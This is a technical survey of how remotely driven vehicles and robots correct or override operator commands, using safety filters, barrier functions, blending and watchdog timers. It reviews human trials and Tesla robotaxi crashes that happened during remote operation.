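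CARMEL had a steering lag of 0.3 s and an update time of 0.065 s, so its speed multiplied by the total delay was 0.29 m at full speed. For the example vehicle at 5 m/s with the same delays, the product is 1.8 m, and its forces would have to change about six times more gently with distance. Such forces would have to extend much further from obstacles and would interfere with the operator long before there was any danger. Koren and Borenstein suspected that other researchers had missed the problem because they worked in simulation or with slow robots.

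They replaced virtual forces with the vector field histogram, which finds open directions instead of adding up forces, and it produced smooth motion on the same hardware. *Steer with Me* (Schimpe and Diermeyer, 2020) still uses virtual forces to correct a remote driver's steering on the road, but inside a controller that predicts the car's motion and enforces a hard limit on the field's strength. Predicting the motion deals with the lag directly if the model of the car is good. The evidence for this design comes from simulation.

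### Adjusting the command as little as possible

Virtual forces change the operator's command whenever something is nearby, even if the command was safe. A safety filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe command. The software that Zhang and Jasiobedzki tested on tracked robots works similarly, and makes only changes that the vehicle can physically carry out.

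The filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise (new command − operator's command)², with the new command inside the safe set

The safe set contains all commands that meet every safety condition. If the operator's command is in the set, the vehicle does not change it.

A case with speed alone shows how this works. The example vehicle is moving slowly, with 3 m of clear ground ahead, when the operator pushes the stick to 5 m/s. The software has a delay of 0.1 s, brakes at 3 m/s² and must keep a margin of 0.5 m, which leaves 2.5 m for stopping:

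0.1 × speed + speed² / 6 ≤ 2.5

The filter sends about 3.6 m/s, the highest speed that satisfies this. The limit then falls as the vehicle advances, to 2.7 m/s with 2 m of clear ground, 1.5 m/s with 1 m, and zero at the margin. The vehicle will stop there even if the operator keeps holding the stick fully forward.

Many filters express the safety condition with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The command must satisfy

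rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, when it is small it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts out safe and always meets the condition can never cross the edge.

The choice of h and γ determines how intrusive the filter is. If h is the clear distance minus the 0.5 m margin, a vehicle driving straight at an obstacle must keep its speed at or below γ × h. Idaho National Laboratory's event horizon amounts to the same rule without the margin. A vehicle travelling at this limit has to decelerate at γ times its speed, so if its brakes can provide 3 m/s² and its top speed is 5 m/s, γ can be at most 0.6 per second. At that value, the filter starts slowing a vehicle travelling at top speed when it is 8.8 m from the obstacle.

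If the designer also subtracts the stopping distance from h, the filter can wait until 5.2 m to intervene. Both filters prevent the collision, but the simpler one interrupts many more approaches that the operator had under control. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states more generally that a larger safe region can make a filter less conservative, but how often it intervenes also depends on the barrier and the filter's design.

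Once the filter can adjust steering as well as speed, the designer has to define "nearest". Suppose the obstacle 3 m ahead is a post, and the example vehicle could avoid it either by steering 20° to the left or by staying straight and cutting the commanded speed by 1.4 m/s. If the filter treats 20° of steering as equal to 1 m/s of speed, steering is the smaller change and the vehicle swerves. If it treats 10° as equal to 1 m/s, slowing is the smaller change and the vehicle brakes. The mathematics doesn't determine which weighting to use. On a track with a drop to the left, a designer would probably weight steering changes very heavily.

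*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) describes a controller that can brake and steer, but with a limit on how far it may depart from the operator's steering. The limit keeps the vehicle's behaviour recognisable to the operator but rules out some evasive manoeuvres. With a 10° limit, the vehicle in the last example would have to brake.

In tests, filters have prevented collisions even when the commands were very bad. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a simulation in which a poorly trained driving program took the place of the driver. Without the filter, the program hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times in four road layouts, and with the filter it never did. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a real robot with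 only a camera, which received a constant command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s. In a library it slowed to let someone cross and steered away from a fixed obstacle, and in a lobby it turned away from a wall and stopped for a pedestrian. A constant forward command imitates an operator who has stopped paying attention fairly well, but it imitates one who steers against the filter less well. The low speed also left plenty of time to react.

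### Why the guarantee has limits

A barrier function's guarantee applies to a system that checks its commands continuously, but real software checks at intervals and holds each command until the next check. At 5 m/s, a vehicle with a 0.1 s interval travels half a metre between checks, the entire margin in the speed example.

*Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter to move a group of humanoid robots around obstacles. One robot in the group is under remote control, and the filter treats it as standing still between updates. The other robots also have limited acceleration. Because of these limitations, the paper calls its filter a safety intervention and does not claim that it guarantees collision-free movement.

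Limits can also conflict. The example vehicle is 1 m wide, so with a margin of 0.5 m on each side it needs a gap of 2 m. At a gateway 1.8 m wide, no forward command satisfies both margins, although the vehicle would fit with 0.4 m to spare on each side. The filter holds it at the gate, much as virtual forces kept robots out of doorways. The designer can have the software shrink the margins at low speed or ask the operator for permission, but has to choose beforehand, because the optimisation returns no usable command when none is permitted.

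When all other commands fail, the vehicle can usually still stop. But stopping is also unsafe if a truck is reversing toward the vehicle, and a ditch behind the vehicle may prevent it from backing away.

A filter can trap a vehicle even where a way out exists, because it picks the best command for the present moment and does not plan a route. If slowing down always changes the command less than steering does, the vehicle will slow to a halt in front of a single post in an open field. An autonomous robot might stay there, but a remote operator can steer round the post, so such traps matter much less when someone is driving.

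### Blending the two commands

Blending combines the operator's command and the automation's command all the time:

final command = α × operator's command + (1 − α) × automation's command

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the operator has full control, and at 0 the automation does. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses this formula with a constant weight to combine joypad commands with those from VFH+, a successor to Koren and Borenstein's histogram method. The calculation is trivial, and the operator always has some influence. Because the weight is constant, there is no point at which control returns to the operator.

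The average of two safe commands can be dangerous. Suppose the example vehicle is heading for a post, and the operator steers 10° left while the automation steers 10° right. Either command would miss the post, but with equal weights the result is 0° and the vehicle hits it. Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If the vehicle needs to steer at least 6° in either direction to get past, every α between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision.

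*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) calls such failures catastrophic and says they can be very hard to predict. An earlier paper, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), attributes the inflexibility to the automation supplying only one best action, which the formula averages with the operator's. If the automation kept several good actions under consideration, it could choose one that passes the post on the operator's side.

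*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an experiment that confirmed the problem. It searched for situations in which a shared-control robot fails, using a simple scene with one goal and one obstacle. The search found collisions even when the simulated human's input was nearly ideal. In some of them, the human's and the robot's inputs would each have avoided the obstacle, but on opposite sides.

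One remedy is to check the command after blending. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues do this for robot arms in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Their software blends the operator's target position for the robot's hand with the automation's, then calculates the joint movements that come closest to the blended target while satisfying a barrier condition for the nearest obstacle.

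Guler and colleagues compared this barrier version with one that only penalised closeness to obstacles, so that the arm could trade some safety for accuracy. In 40 simulated runs through a shelf-like frame, the barrier version averaged 16.8 collisions and the penalty version 19.3, against 44.1 with no obstacle avoidance. Among moving obstacles, the figures were 2.1 with the barrier, 1.6 with the penalty and 13.4 with no avoidance. The barrier did not clearly reduce the number of collisions compared with the penalty, but its collisions were shorter and shallower. Guler and colleagues attribute the collisions that remained with the barrier to the software's discrete steps and approximations.

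Ten people also used the system in virtual reality to pick up cubes among obstacles. Blending without a barrier tended to increase collisions, and adding the barrier after the blend reduced them again. Collisions were lowest with the barrier alone. With so few participants this is only a trend, but it suggests that the barrier was providing the safety. Blending might still be useful for other reasons, such as reducing workload, although the study found no statistically significant difference in workload.

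Controlling an arm in a virtual room is very different from driving a vehicle on mud, but the same order of operations applies to both. In the example with the post, a filter after the blend would reject 0° and look for the nearest safe angle, but 6° left and 6° right are equally near. The design still needs a way to break the tie, such as following the operator's side or a direction chosen beforehand, as in the Navy patent.

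The weight can also vary. Guler and colleagues reduce the automation's share when its target is far from the operator's. This makes sense when the automation is inferring which object a person wants to pick up, since a large gap suggests it has inferred the wrong one. An override would need the opposite rule, because the automation needs the most authority when the operator is steering toward something dangerous, such as an unseen ditch, and the gap is large.

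*Shared Control With Obstacle Avoidance for UGVs* (El Bou, Beck and colleagues, 2025) applies variable blending to ground vehicles, with one person supervising one or more of them. One part of the automatic command follows a planned path, and another uses a barrier function to avoid collisions. The person intervenes with a joystick. A mathematical measure of the person's intent continuously shifts the weight between joystick and automation, so the vehicle can move between fully automatic and shared driving without a switch. El Bou and colleagues tested the method on a real robot in a cluttered indoor space, and on a simulated robot in a virtual warehouse with real control hardware in the loop.

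They also prove that the combined system is asymptotically stable, so deviations die away over time. This addresses the kind of weaving that defeated CARMEL, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle never touches anything. The barrier is part of the automatic command, so a weight that favours the joystick presumably weakens the avoidance as well, unless something checks the final command.

### When the automation is at fault

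All these designs rely on the automation's correction being better than the command it changes. A faulty sensor or a software error can make the correction worse than the command, and a system that adjusts its own authority may then adapt to the fault.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, examine this problem in an aircraft. Some shared-control systems monitor the operator's workload to set limits on automatic assistance. But a faulty assistant changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the pilot's workload, which in turn changes the limits on the assistant. In an earlier method of theirs, the limits drifted along with a growing fault and kept failing to block it.

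The remedy is to run a second model alongside the real system, simulating what the pilot and aircraft would do without assistance. This model, which the fault can't affect, determines how far the aircraft may depart from the unassisted path. A filter then passes on the assistance command closest to the original that stays within those limits. Switching the assistance off satisfies every limit, so the filter always has a permitted command.

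The test simulated an F-16 following a changing pitch angle, with a mathematical model in place of the pilot. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the simulated pilot flying alone.

| Fault in the assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Freezes at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Acts in the opposite direction | +61.9% | +11.1% |
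| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from the faults, but also more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly. It would be harder to use on a UGV because it needs to know the operator's intended path. The simulation provided that path, but on rough ground it is mostly known only to the operator. The filter also treats unassisted control as the safe state. That is reasonable for a trained pilot in steady flight, but a UGV override also has to protect the vehicle from bad commands, such as one that would drive it into a ditch.

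### Giving control back

A safety filter returns control to the operator automatically, because once the operator's command is safe, it is also the nearest safe command, and the vehicle follows it. The return can be very sudden. If the filter is holding the example vehicle's wheels at 5° right to pass a post while the operator holds the stick at 20° left, the wheels swing through 25° once the post is no longer in the way. At 5 m/s, the new turn produces a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s², not far below the 7 m/s² at which the vehicle would tip. A filter that also checks for rollover would limit the turn, but the vehicle would still lurch.

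Speed can jump in the same way. When a dust cloud that was detected as an obstacle disperses, the speed limit may rise from 1.5 to 5 m/s in a single scan. The Navy patent has a simple fix, in which the vehicle slows at once but speeds up in steps. It also removes the avoidance turn gradually, which prevents similar jumps in steering.

The operator does not have full control during a gradual return. If the return takes one second, the example vehicle travels 5 m in that time and might need to turn sharply to avoid a second obstacle. This is a good reason to let a new command end the return early, as the Navy design does. Detecting a new command is harder with a modern joystick than with a keypad, where each command is a separate press. A joystick sends its position continuously, so the software needs some threshold for deciding when the operator has given a new command.

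Latency makes it even harder to return control to the operator. The operator sees the vehicle swerve late and may counter-steer just as the automation lets go. The correction then reaches the vehicle after the swerve is over and pushes it the other way. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* proposes adding graphical feedback to the operator's screen, along with a display that predicts the vehicle's motion to offset large delays. With both, the operator would have a better chance of telling the automation's steering from their own and centring the stick before control returns.

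## What trials and crashes show about automatic intervention

People drive differently when software corrects them. They may speed up because they feel protected, let go of the stick, or push against a correction they dislike. Tests that replace the operator with a simulated driver or a fixed command miss these reactions, so only trials with people at the controls can show how much an intervention helps.

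Krotkov and colleagues ran trials with untrained drivers in 1996, during their work on a lunar rover. Later experimenters have also relied mainly on people who don't drive robots for a living, which makes their results harder to apply to soldiers or commercial remote drivers.

### Shared control and delay in a simulator

Two simulator studies from 2017 looked at how delay changes the value of automatic help. In each, 20 participants with an average age of about 22 drove a small virtual robot around a walled yard full of construction barrels, searching for boxes marked with letters. The robot could detect obstacles within 4 m but couldn't recognise the boxes, so a person had to choose where to look. Each run lasted two minutes, too short to search the whole yard. The experimenters scored runs on boxes found, area covered and collisions, and paid a bonus for the best scores.

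The total delay was either 400 or 800 milliseconds. At the shorter setting, commands took 100 ms to reach the robot and video took 300 ms to come back. At the longer setting, these delays were 300 and 500 ms. The delays were constant, which is easier for a driver than delays that vary.

In the first study, each participant drove 12 scored runs, half with direct teleoperation and half with shared control. Several times a second, the shared control's safety filter predicted the robot's path over the next 0.5, 1 or 1.5 s, assuming the operator held the controls still. If that path led to a collision, the filter changed the speed and turn rate as little as it could to avoid it.

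Delay had the largest effect. Doubling it from 400 to 800 ms reduced the area drivers covered by about four times the amount that shared control added at 400 ms. Shared control helped much more at 800 ms. With it, drivers also had fewer collisions at both delays, and the difference was again larger at 800 ms. This makes sense because software on the robot has current information about nearby obstacles even when the operator's picture is late.

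In a 2006 experiment with a less favourable result, automatic protection reduced driving errors, but drivers took about as long to finish the course with it as without it, even when there was a delay. The 2017 experimenters credit their better result to a better filter. That may be right, but the tasks also differed, since drivers followed a course in the 2006 experiment and searched a yard in the 2017 studies. The 2017 studies included no runs without delay, so they can't show whether the filter would be worth having on a near-perfect link.

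Some collisions happened even with shared control. The filter used a simplified model of the robot's motion, while the simulator also modelled tyre friction and motors, so the robot didn't always follow the predicted path. A real robot would also deviate from its predicted path, which makes the result more believable. Collisions fell when the filter predicted 1 s ahead instead of 0.5 s, but hardly changed when it predicted 1.5 s ahead. Faster vehicles need longer predictions. The example vehicle takes 1.7 s to brake from 5 m/s, so a 1 s prediction can appear safe when the vehicle is already too close to a ditch to stop.

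The second study compared four kinds of shared control in a larger yard, without any direct teleoperation. The filter on the robot did best.

| Kind of shared control | Area covered, compared with the filter on the robot |
|---|---|
| The same filter, running at the operator's station | 2.8% less |
| The robot follows routes midway between obstacles | 4.3% less |
| The operator moves a target point that the robot follows | 6.5% less |

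All three alternatives also led to more collisions. For comparison, raising the delay from 400 to 800 ms also reduced the area by 6.5%.

The filter at the operator's station responded to the stick at once, as did the on-screen line showing the robot's predicted path. But the filter had to estimate the positions of the robot and the obstacles from late data, and its errors outweighed the gain in responsiveness. An operator's sense of control is a poor guide to safety. At 400 ms, more participants strongly agreed that they could easily control events with this version than with the filter on the robot, although they covered less ground and hit more things.

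Drivers liked seeing the possible routes between obstacles, but the direction they wanted was sometimes missing or meant a long detour. The target point moved promptly while the robot lagged behind it, which drivers found hard to manage with a gamepad. Both designs take more of the driving away from the operator than a filter does, and both did worse, which gives some support for leaving safe commands unchanged. However, the experimenters think a mouse or touchscreen might have suited these designs better.

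### A walking robot among pillars

Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, tested shared control on a real 15 kg four-legged robot. Ten people steered it through an 8.1 by 5.4 m laboratory with ten pillars, at no more than 0.4 m/s. Each person made two trips under manual control, two under shared control and one among ropes that the lidar could not detect. They stood beside the room with a clear view of the robot, so the trial did not test the effects of video delay.

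Shared control halved the operators' effort, which Sambhus and colleagues measured as the average squared joystick command, from 0.249 to 0.122. Operators moved the joystick 42% of the time, down from 88% under manual control. Dividing effort by this share gives 0.28 for manual control and 0.29 for shared control, so operators seem to have saved effort by letting go of the joystick, not by steering more gently. Trips took 24.6 s with manual control and 26.4 s with shared control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated manual control slightly easier to use, but nine of the ten would have preferred shared control for a long shift.

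The safety results are much less impressive. The robot hit nothing in any of the 50 trips, including those driven by hand. The average closest distance between the robot's centre and the centre of a pillar was 0.44 m with shared control and 0.45 m without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The closest approach overall was 0.25 m with shared control and 0.16 m without it, but each of these figures comes from a single trip.

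The 0.16 m figure also can't be quite right. The pillars had a radius of 0.125 m, so the robot's centre would have been 3.5 cm from the surface of one, and the robot is far too wide to get that close without touching it. Sambhus and colleagues report a small heading error that can shift the estimated position of a pillar 5 m away by about 0.15 m. They conclude that the trial shows no significant improvement in safety.

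One reason may be that the automation had little authority. The software blended its command with the operator's at a weight of 0.3, which dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator used the joystick. If an operator drives straight at a pillar at 0.4 m/s and the automation commands the same speed in reverse, the robot still walks forward at 0.32 m/s. The automation can therefore steer when the operator lets go of the joystick, but it can do little to counter an operator's mistake.

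In simulation, where the weight stayed at 0.3, the same method improved safety considerably. One simulated operator planned only one step ahead and came within half a metre of a pillar's centre in all ten runs without help, but in none with help. Another gave nearly random commands and reached the target in time in five of ten runs without help and in all ten with it. The people in the laboratory typically came within half a metre with or without help, so they did not get the safety benefit seen in simulation.

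The trips among the ropes are the closest this trial came to testing faulty perception. The lidar missed the ropes, and the operators dealt with them. But these operators could see the ropes directly, while a remote operator might see only a thin line in a compressed picture.

There is less evidence of this kind for wheeled vehicles. Schimpe and colleagues' experiments with a small-scale vehicle show that their speed override works, but they don't show how months of driving with it would affect a driver's habits.

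### Rare hazards, trained drivers and false alarms

Small trials cannot measure rare accidents. In the walking-robot trial, operators made 20 ordinary trips with shared control and had no collisions. If the true collision risk were 14% per trip, there would be a 5% chance of 20 trips without a collision, so the result rules out only a very dangerous system. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 trips, experimenters would need about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

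Experimenters get around this by packing the course with obstacles, as in the 2017 studies, so that collisions happen often enough to count. But a driver surrounded by barrels knows that something is always about to get in the way, whereas the operator of a supply cart may follow an empty track for an hour before a ditch appears. An override is probably most useful when the operator's attention has drifted on a stretch like that, and a two-minute run can't reproduce those conditions.

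The participants' lack of training could distort the results in either direction. Novices give more dangerous commands, so a filter has more collisions to prevent. Professional operators would gain less from it and would also get more of its mistakes. In the earlier example, where 1 command in 1,000 was dangerous, 9% of the detector's interventions were warranted. If training reduced dangerous commands to 1 in 10,000, only 1% of interventions would be warranted. Better drivers are therefore more likely to find the override a nuisance, and a favourable trial with students doesn't show that experienced operators would leave it switched on.

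False interventions rarely occur in a simulator. The 2017 experimenters assumed that the robot's sensors would detect the barrels and walls within range, and there was no tall grass or dust to cause false detections. False interventions would affect the experiment's measures, area covered and collisions, only indirectly, through lost time.

Experimenters could count false interventions directly by recording every command that the software changed, then replaying the original in a simulation to see whether it would have caused a crash. This is difficult because the replay requires an assumption about what the operator would have done next. An operator who knows that the vehicle will brake by itself may hold the stick forward longer than one driving without protection, so the replay could make an intervention look necessary when the override had encouraged the dangerous command.

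### Drivers who count on the override or fight it

An operator who feels protected may drive faster. In the 2017 studies, drivers with an 800 ms delay covered more ground and had fewer collisions when they used shared control. They may have driven more boldly, or they may have just lost less time hitting barrels. If they did drive more boldly, shared control prevented enough collisions to offset the added risk, but this was in a yard where the software had information on every obstacle within range.

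Outdoors, the same boldness could remove the safety margin. Suppose the example vehicle's sensors recognise a ditch at 5.5 m. At 5 m/s, the automation needs 4.7 m to stop the vehicle, which leaves 0.8 m to spare. If the operator has got used to driving a fifth faster, at 6 m/s, the automation needs 6.6 m, and the vehicle reaches the edge still moving at 2.6 m/s.

A worse form of reliance is to stop watching for hazards and treat the override as the normal brake. Suppose that an operator without help fails to brake for 1 ditch in 100, and that the software misses 1 ditch in 20. If the operator stays just as careful and the two fail independently, both miss only 1 ditch in 2,000. If the operator leaves all the braking to the software, the vehicle drives into 1 ditch in 20, which is five times as bad as having no override at all. The break-even point is:

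operator's new failure rate × software's miss rate = operator's original failure rate

With these numbers, the override does harm once the operator fails to brake for more than one ditch in five. If the override is more reliable, operators can be less attentive before it does harm, but it probably also makes them less attentive. None of the trials measured this directly. In the walking-robot trial, joystick activity fell to 42%, which could mean that operators were resting while they watched the robot or that they had begun to leave the task to it. The effort score would be the same either way.

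Operators may also fight the automation. When the software steers right and the operator wants to go left, a natural reaction is to push the stick further left. With a filter, this only makes the vehicle lurch harder when the operator regains control. With blending, the larger command immediately shifts the average, so the operator can steer the vehicle into the obstacle the automation is steering away from.

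The walking-robot trial showed little sign of operators fighting the software. If they had been, they would have pushed the joystick harder, but their effort for each moment of joystick use barely changed. Sambhus and colleagues reduced the scope for conflict by giving way to the operator as soon as the joystick moved. Their software also learns to predict the operator's commands and plans around them. In simulation, this learning cut the typical prediction error by 66%. Giving way is risky, though, because an operator may push hard either in response to a false alarm or because a ditch isn't visible in the camera image, and the joystick input alone doesn't distinguish the two.

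Operators take time to develop reliance on an override or conflict with it, but each participant in the first 2017 study drove only 24 minutes of scored runs. A better trial would give experienced operators the same vehicle for weeks, with the override active only on some days, and record speeds, interventions and how hard the operators pushed against the interventions. It would also include false alarms and real hazards that the software misses, with a safety driver to prevent damage.

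### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas normally drive themselves, but a remote operator can take over when one gets stuck. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported the first two known crashes involving a remote operator. They came to light when Tesla stopped redacting the crash reports it files with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla writes these reports itself, and they are not findings of fault.

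In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and would not go on, so the safety monitor in the car requested help. The remote operator increased the car's speed (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). The car then turned left across the street, climbed the kerb and hit a metal fence (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*). It was going at 8 mph. The reported injury was minor and did not need hospital treatment (Electrek, *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*).

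NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) describes the other Austin crash, in January 2026. The safety monitor again requested help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stationary and drove straight into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping a wing and a tyre.

NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) describes a May 2026 crash in Houston involving a Tesla with nobody inside. The car had stopped on a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was helping it out, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator continued the recovery.

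| Crash | Speed | What the car hit | Operator type in Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | Metal fence | Not marked as remote |
| Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | Construction barricade | "None" |
| Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | Tree stump | Remote |

Automatic braking does not appear in the federal reports on the January and Houston crashes, or in the published accounts of the July crash. Tesla marked its automated driving system as "verified engaged" for all of these crashes, although a remote operator was driving. That entry doesn't show whether any software was checking the operator's commands. The safeguard may have been absent, been switched off, missed the obstacle, or braked too late to do more than soften the impact. The reports are consistent with all of these possibilities, so they are not evidence for or against preemptive control.

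They also don't show that an override would have prevented the crashes. At 9 mph, a vehicle with the example vehicle's brakes and a 0.1 s delay needs 3.1 m to stop. A barricade or a fence is solid and upright, so software should usually be able to detect it from that distance. A stump hidden on a grassy slope is much harder to handle, because software cautious enough to stop for it would also stop for a lot of harmless grass. Tesla's own system also has trouble with thin obstacles. It drove into a metal chain across a car-park entrance in September 2025, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a very similar crash in Dallas in May 2026. An override using the same perception would probably have missed those chains with a remote operator driving.

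Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that two further filings brought the number of remote-driving crashes to five by October. Motorhead (2026) wrote in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that in four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. Tesla's report on the remaining crash gives no reason for the takeover.

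Companies file these reports only after a crash, so the data exclude cases where a remote operator freed a stuck car without hitting anything. That is why every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, a fact Lambert stresses. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Even a known rate would need careful interpretation, because remote operators often take over where the software has already failed, and skilled drivers would probably crash more often there than on an ordinary street.

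The comparison with other companies has a similar problem. Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, two competing robotaxi companies. But Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it has not used remote driving. Its staff advise the car's software, which can reject the advice. Waymo's lack of remote-driving crashes therefore doesn't show that it drives remotely more safely.

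According to Electrek, Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training. Such a speed limit is a crude form of preemptive control that needs no map or camera. With 1.3 s of latency and reaction time and the example vehicle's brakes, an operator needs 1.3 m to stop from 2 mph and 7.9 m from 9 mph. At 2 mph, an operator can therefore stop for an obstacle a car's width away, but only if they notice it. The Tesla in Houston was also moving at 2 mph when it hit the stump.

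## How the vehicle detects that the operator has stopped responding

Fallback control covers two situations that checking the operator's commands can't address. Either the commands stop coming, or they keep coming but nobody is watching the screen. The vehicle has to detect these situations first, and four failures can look much the same from the vehicle. The link may be dead, the link may be slow or work in only one direction, the control station may have crashed, or all the equipment may be working while the operator is absent, distracted or busy with another vehicle.

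| Failure | What reaches the vehicle | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Nothing | A heartbeat with a timeout |
| Slow or one-way link | Late commands, or prompt commands from someone with a frozen picture | Time stamps and checks on the video |
| Failed control station | Nothing, or the same stick position over and over | A heartbeat that depends on the joystick and display software |
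| Inattentive operator | Valid, punctual commands | A dead-man switch or prompts |

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a short message that one part of the system sends to another at fixed intervals. The receiver runs a watchdog timer, which restarts every time a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the vehicle stops or begins another preset behaviour.

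Chandra and colleagues designed a remotely driven wheelchair with two computers. The main one handles the network and video, and sends ten heartbeat signals a second by wire to a simple microcontroller that drives the motors. After five missed heartbeats, or 0.5 s, the microcontroller puts the drive in neutral, and after another second it applies the brake. This division makes sense because a computer running video and network software can freeze while it still has power. Chandra and colleagues specified these timeouts but did not test them.

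On a poor link, the number of missed heartbeats the vehicle allows strongly affects how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose the example vehicle's radio loses one heartbeat in ten at random. At ten heartbeats a second, it will miss three in a row about 32 times an hour, but five in a row only about once every three hours. Waiting for the two extra heartbeats adds 0.2 s to the detection time, in which the vehicle travels 1 m. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller.

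A heartbeat shows only that its source and the path from there to the receiver are working. The wheelchair's heartbeat starts on the wheelchair, so it could continue after the radio link fails, and the design needs a separate check on the age of remote commands. A heartbeat from the control station also tests the radio link, but if a separate program sends it, it may continue after the joystick software freezes. The station should send a heartbeat only after confirming that it has a new joystick reading and the display is still updating.

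*OpenPodcar* (2022) describes a research vehicle whose on-board motor controller shuts down the motors unless a correctly formatted, time-stamped command arrives in time. The driving software must confirm its own status before sending each command. These checks matter because a signal between 0 and 5 volts sets the vehicle's speed, with standstill around 2.5 and reverse below that. A fault that dropped the signal to zero could therefore send the vehicle backwards at full speed.

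The watchdog can fail too. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research platform for automated driving that has two layers of watchdogs. A central watchdog stops all the drive modules if a safety message is late, and each drive module stops by itself if it loses contact with the central computer. The wheelchair lacks this second layer. If its microcontroller froze with the motor output switched on, nothing would cut the power, which Chandra and colleagues list as a gap in their design.

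### Old commands and frozen pictures

A simple watchdog timer can fail on a slow link. Suppose the network holds back two seconds of "full ahead" commands and delivers them all at once, after the operator has centred the stick. Any heartbeats in the batch restart the timer, and the vehicle drives forward on commands the operator has already withdrawn.

The wheelchair discards any command whose sequence number isn't higher than the last one's, which removes duplicates and commands that arrive out of order. Commands that arrive late but in order still pass, so each command also needs a time stamp and a maximum age.

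Checking a command's age requires the station's clock and the vehicle's clock to agree. If the station's clock is 0.4 s behind, a fresh command looks 0.4 s old and the vehicle may reject it. If the station's clock is 0.4 s ahead, the vehicle accepts commands up to 0.4 s older than the limit.

A round-trip measurement avoids this because it uses only one clock. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the vehicle returned each command's time stamp to the station, which compared it with the current time. The round trip took 46.67 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 10.05 ms. However, the round-trip time doesn't show which direction is slow. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measures the video delay and the command delay separately, using synchronised hardware at both ends.

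The video needs a separate check, because a weak link can deliver commands on time even when the operator can't see where the vehicle is going. On the wheelchair, losing the front camera blocks remote driving, while losing a side camera only raises an alert. But the wheelchair's own computer checks whether the frames are recent, so it would detect a failed camera but not video that froze on its way to the operator.

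To detect delayed video, the operator's station could attach to each command the number of the last video frame it displayed. The vehicle's computer would look up when it captured that frame and calculate the frame's age from its own clock. If the frame were 1 s old and the vehicle were moving at 5 m/s, the operator would be steering from a picture taken 5 m back.

### Checking that someone is paying attention

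All these checks can pass even when the operator has stopped responding. On a straight track, an attentive operator may hold the stick still for half a minute, and the signal is the same if the operator has fallen asleep with a hand on the stick or the stick has jammed. Software could look for the tiny movements of the operator's hand, but electrical noise in the joystick can look similar. A spring that centres the stick helps if the operator lets go, but not on a vehicle like the one in the US Navy patent, where the operator sets a speed on a keypad and the vehicle keeps to it.

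A dead-man switch is a control that the operator must keep holding for the vehicle to move. Because a person who collapses or panics may grip harder, some industrial robots have a three-position switch, which stops the machine if the operator lets go or squeezes hard. After a timeout, the wheelchair stays still until the operator has released the dead-man control and pressed it again. Otherwise, if someone had left a weight on the switch, the wheelchair could drive off when the link returned.

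A dead-man switch detects when the operator lets go, but an operator can hold it while looking at a phone. A prompt can also detect inattention, because the operator must press a button or answer a question within a set time. Trains have long had devices of this kind, but they are slow to detect a lapse. If a prompt appears every 60 s and the operator has 5 s to reply, the example vehicle could travel 325 m before it begins to brake if the operator's attention lapses just after a reply. Prompting only when the stick hasn't moved for 10 s would cut this to 75 m and avoid interrupting operators who are actively steering. Preemptive control would still be needed to avoid any ditch within that distance.

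Operators can also learn to press the button without looking up. A question about the picture, such as which side of the track a marker is on, would be harder to answer by reflex, but it would take attention away from the driving. That is a particular problem for an overloaded operator, who may miss the prompt while doing more important work. If the station shows that the operator is busy with another vehicle, slowing this one down is probably more useful than sounding another alarm. Prompts matter most when the vehicle drives itself, because a supervisor may have no reason to touch the controls for an hour.

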